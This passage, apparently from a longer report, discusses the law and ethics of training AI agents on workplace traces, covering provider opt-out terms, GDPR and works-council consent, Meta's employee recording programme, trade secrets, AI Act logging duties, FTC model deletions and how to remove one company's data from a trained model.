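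*Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that Anthropic moved Claude's consumer accounts from opt-in to opt-out in 2025. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) describes a July 2026 revision, which also applies only to consumer accounts and adds details about multi-step tasks and connected apps. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* describes an opt-out for individual users of ChatGPT and Codex. Codex has a separate control for training on full environments, so opting out in ChatGPT doesn't change that setting. Microsoft announced in 2024 that it would train on consumers' Copilot conversations unless they opted out.

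Even if a user has opted out of training, OpenAI may train on a whole conversation if the user rates an answer in it with a thumbs up or down. Anthropic's consumer terms, as ConductAtlas records them, make similar exceptions to the opt-out for feedback and for content flagged in safety reviews.

These defaults matter at work because employees sometimes use personal accounts. If someone in the accounts department pasted the supplier's email into a personal chatbot account, the provider could train on it without the manufacturer's agreement. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* (2026) addresses this risk by banning personal Copilot plans for university code unless the user has switched training off and obtained written approval in advance.

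The terms also limit what customers can do with their own traces. OpenAI's services agreement gives customers ownership of the model's output but, except in permitted cases, prohibits them from using it to develop competing AI models. An archived version of Anthropic's terms bars customers from training competing models without Anthropic's approval. A general office agent sold to other companies could easily count as a competing model, while an in-house invoice model might not. Training only on the employees' corrections would reduce this problem, since the provider's model didn't write them.

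Observations may belong to another party. According to OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), content that ChatGPT retrieves from an outside application belongs to neither the user nor OpenAI and may be subject to the application's own terms. But OpenAI's *Plugin terms* let OpenAI use what an app returns as allowed by OpenAI's agreement with the user or the user's workspace, and that agreement may let OpenAI use the content to improve its services. An accounting software company that connects its product to ChatGPT therefore can't tell from its own contract with OpenAI whether the product's responses will be used for training.

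### Consent at work and works councils

An employee's consent is a weak legal basis for training. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, and an employee who depends on the salary may not feel able to refuse. German law accepts consent at work more readily if the employee benefits from it, but the employee must be able to withdraw it at any time. Most employers would do better to rely on another legal basis and still let employees opt out.

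In Germany, employers whose staff have elected a works council also need the council's agreement before introducing technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. Courts apply this rule to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A log that shows who corrected the agent, when and how often would almost certainly qualify. If the employer and the council can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

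A works agreement could allow training only on redacted traces, ban their use in performance reviews and set a deletion date. But it can't lower the GDPR's standards, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in December 2024. In that case, a German company had copied real staff records, including salaries and tax numbers, to its US parent to test new personnel software. The works agreement covered only some of the data. In May 2025 Germany's Federal Labour Court awarded the employee who brought the case 200 euros for losing control of the data.

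The manufacturer's works council represents only the manufacturer's staff, so it can't agree to anything on behalf of the supplier's clerk.

Providers largely leave it to employers to get permission. OpenAI's service terms make business customers responsible for getting users' consent for administrators to access their content and logs. These clauses are about running the service, so consent given under them wouldn't necessarily cover training.

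### Meta's recording programme

The clearest reported case of an employer recording staff to train agents is Meta's Model Capability Initiative, announced to employees in April 2026. It recorded how people used their computers, not how they worked with an agent, but raised the same questions. The software logged mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on US employees' computers and occasionally took screenshots, according to The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*.

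Meta argued that agents need examples of real computer use. A spokesperson quoted in LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) mentioned mouse movements, buttons and dropdown menus. The company said it protected sensitive content and wouldn't use the data in performance reviews.

Meta's employees at first could not opt out of the programme, and more than 1,800 signed a petition to end it, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They worried about passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared they were helping to build their own replacements. In June Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Then an engineer discovered that data from the programme, including private conversations, was accessible across the company, and Meta suspended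 the programme. Meta has said that participation would be optional if the programme returned, but it has not said whether it trained any models on the data.

The leak happened before memorization became a question. It supports the workers' view that an employer's promise about how it will use data is worth little if the employer can't control who has access to it. But the case doesn't show that employees would reject every such programme, since Meta never tried a voluntary one.

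GitHub trained models on Microsoft employees' interactions with Copilot and reports "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in several programming languages. It gives no figures and doesn't say whether those employees had a choice.

### Who owns the expertise in a trace

Employers can argue that they paid for the work, own the systems and already keep records of what happens on them. Teaching an agent by correcting it during working hours looks much like writing a manual or training a colleague. Better agents could also spare employees from making dull corrections.

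In *The enterprise agent portability problem is coming*, Crimmins, a privacy manager at the games company SEGA of America, contrasts training an agent with training a colleague. When a senior employee trains a colleague, both take what they know to their next jobs. But an agent's record of how an employee handles difficult decisions stays with the employer when the employee leaves, so the employee has to rebuild the same support elsewhere. Crimmins proposes designing agents so that the company keeps its data and professionals can take their ways of working with them.

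The law roughly follows this division for people. In many countries, employers own most of what employees write at work. Employees who leave may use their general skills but not the company's trade secrets. The correction in the invoice trace is hard to classify. The fact that the second invoice replaced the first is company information, but checking for such replacements is a skill any experienced accounts clerk has.

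Pooling would reduce the dependence on a single employer that Crimmins worries about, because the next employer might use the same agent. But it could lower the value of the clerk's experience, since every company in the pool would have a share of it. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that Meta's chief technology officer has described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review. An employee who expects that future has a reason to want payment or job protection as well as privacy. *Indian Workers Are Resisting Efforts to Train Their AI Robot Replacements* (Yadav, 2026) describes a similar conflict in Indian factories.

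Workers also have reason to doubt that the data will stay where it is. ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows* (2026) cites an investigation by three universities that found some of the most common monitoring programs had shared workers' names, email addresses and other personal data with hundreds of outside companies without clearly disclosing it. Most US employees have no equivalent of a works council. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* argues that workers need more bargaining power over how employers use AI. Arria's *AI Is Turbocharging Bosses’ Efforts to Spy on Their Workers* (2026) reports that state legislatures are trying to curb abuses.

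### Confidentiality, trade secrets and professional duties

Business contracts often allow each side to use the other's confidential information only to carry out the contract. If the manufacturer has such an agreement with the supplier, it can't give the supplier's prices to a pool, even with names removed. It would have to get the supplier's permission or leave those traces out. A large company may have thousands of supplier contracts with different wording, and a model that sorts traces would have to match each trace to the contract that applies.

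The manufacturer could also lose protection for its own secrets. In the EU and the US, information counts as a trade secret only if it isn't generally known, it has value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The manufacturer can meet the last condition if it shares traces with a few companies under strict confidentiality terms, but not if it publishes them. A court might also doubt that a company had taken reasonable measures if it put its pricing formula into a pool without checking who could query the model. It is unclear whether the law still treats information as secret when customers could extract it from a model but haven't.

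Some professions have stricter duties.

- **Health:** A US vendor that handles patient data for a hospital may use it only as HIPAA and its contract with the hospital permit. It even needs the hospital's permission to de-identify the data for its own purposes. OpenAI's services agreement bars customers from processing protected health information unless they have signed a separate healthcare addendum.
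- **Finance:** Under US privacy rules, a company that receives customer data from a bank to provide a service generally can't reuse it for something else.
- **Law:** The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that lawyers need a client's informed consent before they put confidential information into an AI tool that learns from its inputs. A standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough.

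A hospital, bank or law firm could still train a model for its own use, subject to these duties. Pooling traces would be much harder, because patients and clients would also have to give permission.

### Duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep some logs, which could be read as support for collecting traces. High-risk AI systems must automatically record events that help identify risks and monitor how the system works. Both the provider and the company using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to delay these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, managing workers and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

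The invoice agent probably isn't high-risk. If the manufacturer used an agent to evaluate its accounts staff, that agent would be high-risk, and Microsoft Copilot Studio's default of keeping transcripts for 30 days would be too short.

A duty to keep a log doesn't include permission to train on it. The Act requires records for safety and oversight, so the GDPR's purpose limitation still applies to any personal data in them. The Act also doesn't require companies to store every email an agent reads. A manufacturer could keep one restricted log for regulators and a separate, redacted set for training, each with its own deletion date.

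### Changed terms and deleted models

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that break their privacy promises, and in January 2024 it made clear that this includes promises to business customers. The next month, it warned that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts using people's data for AI training and discloses this only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. GitHub's change looks different, because the company announced it publicly, set a start date and preserved earlier opt-outs. A vendor that promised customers never to train on their traces, then edited the promise after collecting them, would face a much greater risk of FTC action.

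The FTC can also seek the deletion of models. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete facial-recognition models it had built with users' photos, and in 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. A vendor could likewise lose a whole model, including what the model learned from companies that had given proper permission. But these were settlements with single companies, so they don't establish that every improperly trained model must be deleted.

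### Withdrawing permission after training

Most opt-outs apply only to the future. When a user opts out, OpenAI stops using new conversations for training. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* promises that a deleted conversation won't be used in future training. Neither promise changes a model already trained on the data.

Removing the invoice trace from a trained model would be difficult because the model doesn't store each trace separately. Training on the trace changes many weights slightly, and later training builds on those changes. The vendor can't just subtract the original change, because the later changes would have been different without the trace. The reliable solution is to go back to a version of the model from before the trace and train again without it. The vendor can instead train the current model not to reveal the content, but would struggle to prove that the content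 was gone.

A vendor can plan for withdrawals by training a separate adapter for each company and combining the adapters' predictions. If one of 20 companies left, the vendor would delete its adapter and keep the other 19. But each adapter learns from only one company's traces, which may lose much of the benefit of pooling. The arrangement is also less useful to the clerk, because if the clerk dealt with 15 of the companies, the vendor would have to retrain 15 adapters. Written skills are easier to withdraw than weights, provided the coordinator has recorded which traces each skill came from and members haven't made their own copies.

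Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier training unlawful. But the vendor would still need a legal basis to keep using a model that contained the person's data, and might have to erase that data. To retrain the model without it, the vendor needs everyone else's traces. Deleting all traces as soon as training ends protects people against a later break-in, but makes this retraining impossible.
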